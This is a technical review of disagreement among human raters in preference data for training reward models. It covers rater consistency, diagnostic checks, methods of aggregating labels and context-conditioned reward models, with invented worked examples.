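A language model's confident verdict is a poor sign that people agree. The model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

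### The same pairs in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the item, the rater and the task format. They took 720 pairs of replies from a preference dataset published by Anthropic, split evenly between its "helpful" and "harmless" parts. Thirty-three graduate students judged the pairs after an hour of training. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

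Two students judged each pair in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each reply on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply, or neither, and said how much better it was. Agreement was similar, with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the graded choices. The study therefore does not support the common belief that people compare more reliably than they score.

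The researchers converted each student's scores into choices and compared them with the choices the same student had made directly. These matched 60% of the time, while the direct choices of two different students matched 59% of the time. By this measure, one student's answers varied between formats about as much as direct choices varied between students. The gap is wider after correcting for chance, with agreement of 0.50 for one student across formats and 0.40 for two students in the comparison format. Many mismatches were mild, with one answer being "neither" and the other naming a winner.

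The format also changed which pairs the students disagreed on. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart. This was true of 9.8% of the scores and 13% of the graded choices, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated sets of that size would overlap at roughly 0.11, so the items had some effect. The researchers conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format and the rater than on the item. However, part of the low overlap is probably noise, because with only two students per pair, one mistake can make an item look ambiguous, and mistakes would rarely affect the same item in both formats.

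Adding the labels from the scoring format to the pairs that divided the students didn't reveal a preferred option. Krippendorff's alpha for those pairs rose from −0.69, which indicates opposed answers, to −0.11, which indicates roughly unrelated ones. Small language models (at most 8 billion parameters) did not help identify the divided pairs. The overlap between the items on which models disagreed and those on which people disagreed was below 0.07.

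Given these results, a developer diagnosing a batch of labels collected as choices should collect the repeats as choices too. A student who scores A above B one week and chooses B the next may have reacted to the change from scoring to choosing.

### Raters who reverse their own choices

Repeated labels are the only direct evidence of whether a rater's view is stable. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68.0% of their choices after three days and were less consistent about slight preferences than about strong ones. The researchers then kept only strong preferences for training and testing, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a winner.

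The evidence for that decision is thin. With 46 strong and 29 slight comparisons, the 15-point gap in consistency between them has a 95% interval from about −7 to 37 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to that answer counted as a mismatch, although the person had hardly changed their mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of rater answers. A non-attitude comes from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change when something else stands out. A measurement artifact comes from confusion about the task. A genuine preference is a real view, even if it is not fully settled. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign questions that elicit constructed preferences, and repair the task or screen raters when they find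 artifacts.

To study consistency over time, they examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person's scores for exactly the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 44 cases come from the 136 inconsistent pairs mentioned in the first section. Only 65 of those pairs had identical replies, so the inconsistency in the other 71 may partly reflect real differences between replies.

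All 18 small-talk cases were non-attitudes, and all four cases in which the user set a task were constructed preferences. This pattern is partly circular, because the researchers used the type of content to classify the cases. Still, it suggests a complication for mixed prompts, where one label has to cover several intentions. A rater may have a firm view on the email in the hospital message but none on how a chatbot should answer "Sorry for dumping this on you".

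The researchers tested the effect of framing with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. They judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The rate of these large differences ranged from 5.0% for a harmless question about executives to 24.2% for the reactor request, so wording had more effect on technical and alarming content.

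They also define order consistency as whether a rater makes the same choice when the two replies swap places. They recommend testing it but did not do so.

Inconsistent raters also affected the harm labels. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within one type of harm with how much they varied across a random selection of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the verdicts. Their appendix lists 17 reversals for panels of consistent raters and another 11 for panels of inconsistent ones. These 28 reversals would be 18.7% of a 150-prompt dataset, so the published figure may combine the two groups. If so, the filter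 itself reversed about 11% of the verdicts.

The measure also penalises raters for distinguishing between prompts of the same type. A rater who gives every prompt about violence a score of 100 has no variation within that type and looks perfectly consistent, while one who separates mild cases from severe ones looks inconsistent. The filter may therefore have favoured strict raters over those who made finer distinctions. Exact repeats avoid this problem because identical items should get the same score.

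Having raters label the same items again can also change how we interpret their disagreements. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Both changed their scores most on the texts where they had originally disagreed most. After the second round, the correlation between the two annotators was 0.678, higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. Some of this is expected, since a very large gap often means that someone gave an odd score the first time. Scoring subjectivity is also a different task from choosing between replies. Still, the result suggests that sharp disagreements don't always reflect firmly held views.

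Repeats will miss a change that affects all raters together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or fatigue may change what raters reward. For example, raters who have spent hours on distressing messages might all begin to favour warmer replies and still agree with each other. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data. A developer could look for the effect with little effort by showing some pairs early in one shift and late in another, then checking whether raters' choices move in the same direction.

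### What reading traces show

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how raters read before they chose. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of the Anthropic dataset. The text was blurred except around the mouse cursor, so the cursor's path showed what each person read and for how long. Krippendorff's alpha for the choices was 0.25.

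Raters who went back and forth between the two replies, took longer paths through the text, or read more slowly disagreed with others more often, but returning to a section after leaving it was more common among raters who agreed. Most of those who reread anything finished with the reply they went on to choose, which looks like a final check. Raters who disagreed read only about 7% more slowly than those who agreed, so reading time is weak evidence about any one label.

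Traces of how raters move between replies are more useful for choosing which pairs to show again than for explaining why labels disagree. A rater may alternate between two replies because they are equally good, because the prompt is unclear, or because one is warmer and the other is shorter, and a trace cannot show which.

The study also found that raters returned to the prompt in only 26% of cases, so a rater who has forgotten the two-sentence limit will often not see it again. Raters tended to skip the ends of replies, especially the reply they rejected. A kind line below the email may therefore count for less than the same line above it, because fewer raters see it. Raters showed no general tendency to favour the first or second reply.

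### Five checks for a batch of labels

The following procedure combines these methods, but nobody has validated it as a whole. It starts with all the pairs on which raters disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed, because raters also agree when they all make the same mistake.

The same raters judge these pairs again some days later, with the replies in the opposite order. In both sessions, they pick what the user wants from a short list before they see the replies. After the second choice, they score the components, give a reason and say whether each reply would be acceptable. The developer then checks for each cause in turn:

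1. **Error.** Compare the scores with anything in the text that has a right answer, such as the number of sentences. Then show raters their earlier labels and reasons and ask whether these still seem valid. A label that contradicts the text, or that its own author withdraws, is an error.
2. **Unstable judgement.** Look for raters who reverse their choice without changing their reading of the prompt and without correcting an error.
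3. **Different readings.** Group the labels by the intention that raters picked. If raters agree within the groups but not between them, the prompt is ambiguous. A rater who changes both reading and choice between sessions belongs here too.
4. **Different weights.** Among raters with the same reading, compare the component scores. If these match and the choices still differ, the raters weigh the components differently. They should make similar trade-offs on other messages.
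5. **Taste.** If raters think both replies serve the user's intentions equally well, and their reasons concern wording, layout or length, the choice is a matter of taste.

Errors and reversals come first because they can imitate all the other causes. A pair can still have more than one.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) provides some evidence for asking raters to review their labels. For 500 items known to divide people, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. They then judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. The number of items with several labels fell after they reviewed their own answers and fell further after they reviewed each other's. The researchers conclude that ordinary variation often hides errors. Raters of chatbot replies may defer to a confident colleague, so they should review their own reasons before they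 see anyone else's.

The questions may influence the choices. Someone who has just ticked "wants comfort" may be more likely to prefer Reply B. To measure this, the developer can leave the question out for a random third of the raters and compare their choices with those of the other raters.

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one person's consistency. This is optimistic for pairwise choices, because if a rater matches their earlier choice 70% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to rank ordinary raters.

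### Six divided pairs

In this invented batch, six raters judged each pair twice.

| Message | Replies | First choices | Repeats that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So nervous about my interview! Which train in this timetable gets me there by nine?" | The right train; good wishes and a train that arrives at 9:10 | 4 to 2 | 5 of 6 |
| "My dog ate some grapes and I'm panicking. Can it wait until morning?" | Call a vet now; stay calm and wait | 3 to 3 | 5 of 6 |
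| "Ugh, Mondays. Explain compound interest in one paragraph." | Two similar explanations, one a little clearer | 4 to 2 | 4 of 6 |
| "My rent's gone up again. I don't know what to do." | Ways to challenge the increase; sympathy and a question about how the user is coping | 3 to 3 | 5 of 6 |
| The hospital message | Reply A; Reply B | 3 to 3 | 6 of 6 |
| "You were brilliant yesterday! Now write a birthday message for my boss." | A playful message; a formal one | 4 to 2 | 6 of 6 |

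Agreement statistics barely distinguish these pairs. Two randomly chosen raters agree 40% of the time on a three-to-three split and 47% of the time on a four-to-two split. The other records, however, show that the pairs need quite different treatment.

Two raters gave full marks for accuracy to a response with the wrong train. One corrected the mistake when labelling it a second time, and the other withdrew the label after rechecking the timetable. Both labels were errors, so the remedy is better instructions, such as a rule to check times against the timetable, or a screen that keeps the timetable in view.

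For the prompt about the dog, accuracy scores ranged from 1 to 5, and the raters' reasons amounted to guesses. Grapes can poison dogs, so the reassuring reply is dangerous. Adding more raters of the same kind could produce a confident majority for the wrong answer, so the developer needs vets instead.

Two raters of the compound interest prompt reversed their choices without changing how they read it or finding a mistake. Across both sessions, eight of the 12 labels favoured the clearer explanation. If each new label has a two-in-three chance of doing the same, a majority of five raters will pick that explanation 79% of the time, and a majority of 15 about 91%. More raters help here because the slips are random and there is a real difference between the responses. If the labels had split evenly over many raters, it would be sensible to record a tie.

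In the rent example, three raters thought the user wanted advice and chose the practical reply. The other three thought the user wanted to vent and chose the sympathetic one. On the repeat, one of the second group decided the user wanted advice and switched to the practical reply. The raters need the missing context or an instruction on how to read such messages. If nobody can find out what the user meant, the pair has no single correct label.

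All six raters of the hospital message said that the user wanted an email and would welcome some kindness. They nearly agreed in their scores for how well each reply followed the instruction and how warm it was, and each made the same choice when asked again. They differ in how much weight they give each quality, much as the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues differed in their clinical standards. If the developer has a policy on which quality comes first, adding it to the guide as a priority rule will produce agreement. Without such a policy, the pair has no single label. Using different raters is appropriate only if the panel's priorities don't resemble those of the chatbot's users.

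**The birthday message.** The raters agreed about what the user wanted, scored both replies equally for doing the task, and found both acceptable. Their reasons for preferring one were about tone, so the disagreement is a matter of taste and there is again no single correct label. An instruction to prefer playful messages would only replace the raters' taste with the developer's.

Answers to the question about acceptability need to be compared with chance. In *Hidden Consensus*, three Malaysian participants judged whether each of three replies to 107 prompts was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies each won a majority, which the paper presents as evidence that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and at that rate, random acceptance would produce the same outcome for about 80% of prompts. The result could therefore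 reflect generous raters as much as shared approval of particular replies. At the same rate, six raters would all accept both birthday messages by chance less than 1% of the time.

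## Turning disagreeing labels into training data

A developer that knows why raters split still has to turn their votes into training data. In the earlier pool of raters with weights from 0.3 to 0.9, each rater of the hospital message chose Reply A, the bare email, with probability 0.55 and Reply B, the sympathetic one, with probability 0.45. The developer can reduce such votes to one winner, keep them all, discard the pair or ask someone else to decide. It can also change what the reward model learns, by giving it a separate score for each component or a statement of what the user wanted.

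### Majority vote

The simplest method labels each pair with the reply that got more votes and discards the vote count. It works well against random slips. If every rater prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time, a single vote is right 80% of the time and a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

The gain is much smaller when the pool itself is divided. Suppose the developer draws new raters for each pair. A majority of three picks A when all three raters do, or when exactly two do:

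0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.575

The extra raters make the panel a little more likely to reproduce the pool's slight preference for A, without settling which reply is better. But the reward model is trained only on which reply won, so over many pairs like this one it fits the gap in scores that matches how often A wins.

| Labels used for training | Share for A | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
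| Every vote | 55.0% | ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 |
| Majority of 3 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| Majority of 5 | 59.3% | 0.38 |
| Majority of 15 | 65.4% | 0.63 |

When raters disagree, using the majority label makes the preference look stronger as more raters vote. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show in *How many labelers do you have?* that, in general, majority labels inflate the scale of the fitted model roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of raters, while a model fitted to every vote keeps the right scale.

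The distortion is worse if the same five people label the whole dataset and have steady priorities. The panel then favours the same kind of reply in every such pair, and the labels look unanimous even though the result depends on who happened to join the panel.

Some developers weight each vote by the rater's estimated reliability, a practice that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes. This reduces the influence of careless raters. But if the estimate is based on how often a rater agrees with the others, the weighting also reduces the influence of a careful minority who prioritize responding to the person over carrying out the command.

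Some evidence of overconfidence comes from a related task, separating hateful posts from merely offensive ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that classifiers trained on majority labels for this task were overconfident on posts where annotators disagreed. The paper only hypothesises that the same is true of reward models, and it acknowledges that a two-to-one split may come from one annotator misreading the post.

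### Keeping every vote

A developer can instead put all the votes into the training data, or replace the winner with a "soft label" such as 0.55 for A. The penalty for the pair becomes

−[0.55 × ln P + 0.45 × ln(1 − P)]

where P is the model's probability for A. This is smallest when P is 0.55, which gives the gap of 0.20.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of combining the same toxicity ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each reply. They then fine-tuned seven models on the combined ratings.

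| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gave about three labels per reply (5,475 ratings of 1,761 replies), which may explain part of its lead. The extra labels cannot explain all the differences, because averaging did almost as well with one label per reply. If three raters give a 2, a 5 and a 5, the average of 4 still partly reflects the low rating, whereas a majority vote gives 5 and discards it.

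The raters rated single replies, and the prompts were not chosen to mix intentions. The only outcome measured was toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. The experiment therefore shows which labels best reduced toxicity, but not which best represented the raters.

In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical analysis, estimates from all the votes improve faster with extra raters than estimates from majority votes when the statistical model correctly describes how raters choose. When the model is wrong, estimates from all the votes can stop improving as raters are added, while those from majority votes continue to improve. However, the theory assumes that all raters share one underlying standard and differ only in how noisily they apply it, so its argument for majority voting does not cover raters with different priorities.

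Keeping the votes on mixed prompts still leaves it unclear whether the raters were nearly indifferent or sharply split, since either can produce a gap of 0.20. Some researchers use the distributional reward models described earlier for this reason.

The next stage of training can also erase the balance that the votes preserved. Developers usually train the chatbot to maximize its reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from its starting version. If the starting version writes A and B equally often, the ideal trained chatbot writes A more often than B by a factor of e^(gap/β). When β is 0.1, a gap of 0.20 makes it write A 88% of the time, and the gap of 0.38 from majorities of five makes it write A 98% of the time. The chatbot would reproduce the 55% in the votes only if β were 1.

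### Dropping split items

A stricter developer trains only on pairs that raters agree about, since these should contain fewer mistakes. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) makes the same case about feedback from automatic evaluators. It keeps a chatbot's replies only if the evaluators are confident and their scores vary little, and argues that label noise limits what any training method can recover.

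A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs removes nearly all divided pairs. If each of five raters has a 55% chance of preferring reply A, they all agree on only 6.9% of pairs. On easy pairs, where each rater has a 95% chance of choosing the better reply, they all agree on 77%. If 20% of the original pairs are divided and the rest are easy, about 2% of the pairs that remain after filtering are divided.

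The preference also looks stronger than it is in the few comparisons that remain. A wins 73% of them, which implies a gap of 1.00, five times the gap in the votes. Keeping only unanimous panels always multiplies the gap by the number of raters.

The filter does less harm when a third reply serves every intention. Nearly everyone prefers Reply C, the kind line with a two-sentence email, to both A and B. Those pairs survive the filter, and they are the most useful training data for the hospital message. The filter does more harm with a message like "My rent's gone up again. I don't know what to do", when the user wants either practical steps or a listener and a reply that attempts both may satisfy neither intention. The reward model will still score replies to such messages, but based on what it learned from prompts without this conflict.

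Published measurements of the damage from dropping disagreement are indirect. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, keeping only the replies that all raters scored the same gave by far the weakest result. But raters differed on 85.3% of the replies, counting even a 4 against a 5 as a difference, so this filter left only about 260. No other treatment used a random sample of that size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dropping disagreement from the effect of having little data.

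*Less Data, Better Alignment* reports that replies were slightly less varied after filtering, and that the stronger of its base models did not improve on a standard conversation test. Neither study counted mixed prompts before and after the filter, though any developer whose prompts are labelled by type could do so in an afternoon.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) tries to filter out ambiguous prompts by discarding pairs whose reward scores differ by more than one point, on the grounds that large gaps often come from prompts with several possible interpretations. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their reward model produced larger gaps on pairs that raters agreed on than on pairs that divided them, so a rule like this might remove more of the agreed pairs. The two studies used different reward models, and their scales may not match.

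Filtering affects tests as well as training data. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for reward models in *RewardAnything*, keeping only the rankings that two human checkers both considered valid. The checkers agreed on 89% of the rankings they checked, with a kappa of 0.57. A high score on the benchmark doesn't show how well a reward model would do on the items they disagreed about.

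### Adjudication

In adjudication, someone outside the panel decides the pairs on which raters disagree. This is the right treatment when a fact can settle the disagreement, as in the example of the dog that ate grapes.

Language models now do some of the labelling. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pipeline, several strong models judge each pair after seeing similar pairs that people have labelled. The pipeline combines each model's repeated answers, then combines the results across models to limit the bias of any one model.

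When raters differ in priorities, the adjudicator is one more rater, but one who can overrule the others. Suppose three raters judge each pair, each with the usual 0.55 probability of choosing A, and an adjudicator settles every split in favour of B because it puts the person first. A then wins only when all three raters choose it, which happens 16.6% of the time, so the final labels favour B by about five to one even though the raters leaned slightly towards A.

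A developer can defend that result if the adjudicator applies a published policy, but should still keep the votes that the decision replaced. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority and formally record dissenting opinions. A dataset could likewise include the final label, the original votes and the adjudicator's reason.

### Acceptable replies that lose

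All these methods can discard a reply that most raters would accept. *Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study of acceptable replies, tried to measure this loss. On 85 of its 107 prompts, picking a single winner would have discarded at least one other reply that most raters accepted.

The paper gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya and "1963" for the formation of Malaysia, but a reward model trained to prefer one date learns to score the other lower.

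Picking winners also exaggerated the differences between the three reply positions:

| Reply position | Prompts it won | Prompts where most raters accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

Ties probably account for part of this exaggeration. On 44 of the prompts, two or more replies tied for the lead, so the winner depended on an arbitrary rule. A rule that picked the first reply in the list would favour A.

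Rater generosity could also explain the result, even under a stricter standard. If participants had accepted replies at random at their overall rate, 18% of prompts would have had several unanimously accepted replies, compared with the 21.5% that the study found. The participants' written reasons show that some rejected winners had a coherent case behind them, but the counts alone cannot show how many. The researchers did not train a reward model, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

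Despite these doubts, a separate question about acceptability is worth asking, because it records what a choice between two replies leaves out.

No method of counting raters' votes can recover a preference for a reply they never saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) sampled replies from 21 chatbots and used GPT-4o to judge the values they expressed. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four replies in a set expressed traditional or survival values. If a developer's chatbot never writes anything like Reply C, raters can only choose between two unsatisfactory replies.

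### A separate reward for each component

Raters who disagree about whether response A or B is better overall may still agree that A follows the instruction better and that B is warmer. A developer can train one reward model on the instruction-following labels and another on the warmth labels, then combine their scores using one of the rules described earlier.

This avoids a confusion that single labels cause. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to help examine two datasets. In one, raters had marked the safer of two replies, but 82.2% of the winning replies were still unsafe. In Anthropic's dataset, a reply could lose for being less helpful, and 87.2% of the losing replies were safe. Requiring a safe winner and an unsafe loser left only 11.8% of 92,840 pairs.

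Labels built from components can also stay mostly the same when raters disagree considerably about those components. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, four language models judged the same replies. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.998 on the type of answer to 0.379 on faithfulness to the sources. A fixed hierarchy of components then determined the winner of each pair. When the other models' answers replaced those of the main judge, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

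The separate scores for a mixed prompt have no common unit. A Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently raters choose, so components that people judge more reliably get larger gaps. Suppose 95% of raters say that A follows the instruction better, and 80% say that B is warmer. The gaps are 2.94 and 1.39. If a developer averages the two components, A leads by 0.78 overall, even if the difference in warmth matters just as much to users. The developer has unintentionally given the less reliable component less influence. Fitting the weights to overall choices, as Cao and colleagues did, would correct for this.

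Training for two qualities at once can limit the improvement in one of them. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity by 0.243 when they trained on toxicity ratings alone, but by only 0.159 when they added ratings of emotional awareness, and emotional awareness did not improve significantly. Raters also judged 20.8% of the emotionally aware replies to be toxic, so the two qualities are less opposed than they may seem.

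The results for each component can also be used in training without a rule for combining them. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) does this for image generators. It gives the generator a record of each outcome during training, such as "win tie" for an image that was more attractive than the other and equally faithful to the prompt. The record for A against B would be "win" on the instruction and "lose" on warmth. A chatbot trained this way might do well on both when given "win win", but the method has not been tested on text.

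### Inferring the context first

If raters disagree because they read the message differently, they are answering different questions. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes handling such cases in two steps. A model first infers the context, such as what the user wants, and then predicts the preference within that context.

They showed that the error in the predicted gap between two replies has an upper limit with two parts:

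error ≤ (error in the true context) + (difference between the predictions for the true and the guessed context)

Suppose the writer of the hospital message wanted only the email, so A's true lead is 2 points. Given that intention, the model would predict a lead of 1.5. But it wrongly infers that the writer also wanted comfort, and so predicts that B leads by 1. The first part of the error is 0.5 and the second is 2.5, for a total of 3. Better preference labels could remove only the first part, because the second comes from misreading the message.

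To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs in which changing the context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the essay with nutritional facts, while a student in a business competition needs the one about the food industry. An ordinary reward model picked the right reply 51% of the time without context, 87% with a one-sentence criterion, and 98.5% after training on such pairs.

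Real votes from Chatbot Arena were much harder to predict. Adding a plausible context, which GPT-4 wrote from the prompt and both replies, raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also told which reply had won, but no deployed system would have that information. Inferring what the user wanted was therefore harder than judging the replies once the context was known.

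The two-step approach also lets developers change how they combine the contexts. Pooled votes record how often each reply wins but little about how much better it is. Suppose that A is 3 points better for the 55% of users who want only an email, and B is 10 points better for the 45% who need comfort. A still wins 52% of the pooled votes, although B is better by 2.85 points on average. With separate estimates for each context, developers could choose the reply with the higher average.

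### Conditioned reward models since 2024

Later work gives reward models the context in several forms. The model in *RewardAnything*, for example, takes a written principle as input along with the prompt and replies, then outputs an explanation, scores and a ranking. For the hospital message, a developer could switch from the "command first" policy to "acknowledge, then do the task" without collecting new labels, though someone would still have to choose the policy.

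The context can also be part of the prompt. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four replies in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then rewrote each request four times so that each reply was the right one for one version. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%, and ranked the right reply first among the four only 49.3% of the time. Even an explicit request for a certain kind of reply often fails to change a reward model's ranking.

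Too much context can also reduce accuracy. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a profile of an imaginary user with about 200 statements of values and four style preferences, one of them for warm or cold replies. With the full profile, the best models chose the reply that suited the user less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, though the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. When values and style pointed to different replies, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style preferences. A similar model might choose a warm reply for a user who likes warmth, even if the reply exceeds a two-sentence limit set in the message.

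Other models infer the standard from examples of a user's choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) estimates a probability for each pair instead of picking a single winner. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that choices alone are not enough to identify the standard, so it also uses the time each choice took. The reading traces described earlier suggest treating these times with caution, since raters slow down for many reasons.

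The closest approach to conditioning on intention is that of Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*. A module infers the intentions behind a prompt, and training then adds a bonus to the reward:

new reward = old reward + λ × (similarity between the reply and the inferred intentions)

The module estimates a separate probability for each intention, so it can mark the same request as both "wants an email" and "wants comfort". The researchers report win rate gains of up to 24.8 points on a benchmark of culturally varied requests.

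A wrong inference about what the writer wants shifts the reward toward the wrong response. If the bonus adds 0.5 points to A, the gap of 0.20 becomes 0.70, and the predicted share for A rises from 55% to 67%. If the module infers that the writer mainly wants comfort and gives the same bonus to B, A's share falls to 43%. The module also checks statements against Wikipedia and keeps only those it can verify. This works for questions of fact, but not for statements about the writer's state of mind, such as "I can't think straight".

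### Noise to reduce or values to keep

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise point out that raters misread prompts, get tired and click the wrong button. A model that learns these mistakes is worse for everyone, including people with minority preferences. This view underlies the filtering in *Less Data, Better Alignment* and the relabelling in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and the low test-retest agreement of preference labels supports it.

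*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by contrast, accepts that developers should correct errors, but holds that people legitimately differ in how they weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy, and that preserving this variety is an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German). *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* adds that choosing an aggregation method resembles choosing a voting rule, because it determines whose view counts.

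Some of the evidence assumes that disagreement reflects real differences in values, which is what the two sides dispute. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) keeps different groups' preferences separate while training the reward model. It tests this on 60 simulated raters in three groups, where each group has consistent criteria that conflict with the others'. The simulation deliberately excludes noise, so it can show how averaging affects real differences in values, but not how common those differences are.

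A labelling batch can often show whether raters disagree on its pairs because their choices vary by chance or because they have different firm priorities, sometimes even without repeated judgements. Suppose each rater judges 20 pairs like A and B, and the overall share for A is 55%. If every rater chooses A with a probability of 0.55 each time, 96% of them will choose it between 7 and 15 times. If the raters have firm priorities, about 55% of them will choose A nearly every time and the others almost never. The overall share is the same in both cases, so only the records of individual raters can distinguish them.

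| Pattern in the batch | Treatment it favours |
|---|---|
| Raters reverse or withdraw their own labels, and most labels still favour one reply | Correct the errors, then take a majority of a larger panel |
| A checkable fact decides the pair | Adjudication by someone qualified |
| Raters agree within each reading of the prompt but not between readings | A reward model conditioned on the intention |
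| Readings and component scores match, and raters repeat their different choices | Separate component rewards with a published weight, or every vote |
| Raters accept both replies and differ only in taste | Every vote, or a tie |
| Nobody recorded readings, repeats or reasons | Every vote, until better evidence arrives |

Dropping a pair is appropriate when both replies are unusable or the prompt makes no sense. Disagreement alone is a poor reason to drop one, because it can come from careless labelling or from a hard question.

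### What a dataset should publish

People who receive only the winner of each comparison have to accept how the developer handled disagreement between raters. Cheng and colleagues argue that datasets should generally include the raw labels, since later users can clean them themselves. HelpSteer2 first included only average scores, and its publishers later added the individual scores.

For the hospital message, a published record might look like this invented one. The scores run from 0 to 5, with Reply A first.

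| Rater | What the user wants | Instruction | Warmth | Acceptable | Choice | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email only | 5, 2 | 0, 4 | A | A | A |
| 2 | Email and comfort | 5, 2 | 0, 4 | A and B | A | A |
| 3 | Email and comfort | 5, 2 | 0, 4 | B | B | B |
| 4 | Email and comfort | 5, 3 | 1, 4 | A and B | B | A |
| 5 | Email only | 5, 2 | 0, 3 | A | A | A |

The majority label would be "A is better". In the full record, raters 2 and 3 read and scored the replies identically but made opposite choices, so they weigh the components differently. Rater 4 has no settled view. A researcher could train on the majority label, all five votes or the component scores, or study the two readings separately. Each rater needs their own anonymous code throughout the dataset so that researchers can check whether that rater is consistent.

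The release should also include the raters' instructions. Yu and colleagues note that many public datasets do not document the criteria their raters used. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* adds that since 2022 the developers of major models have almost stopped describing who their raters are, and recommends recruiting raters to match a defined population, as surveys do. Pitis and colleagues called for human preference data with the context written down, because their own data came from a language model.

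Studies should report rater agreement separately for each type of prompt. If two raters agree on 80% of simple requests and 50% of mixed prompts, and mixed prompts make up a tenth of the data, overall agreement is a reassuring 77%, even though the labels for mixed prompts are no more consistent than coin tosses. A table by prompt type would show this. It should also give the number of pairs of each type before and after any filtering, which studies of filtering have so far left out.
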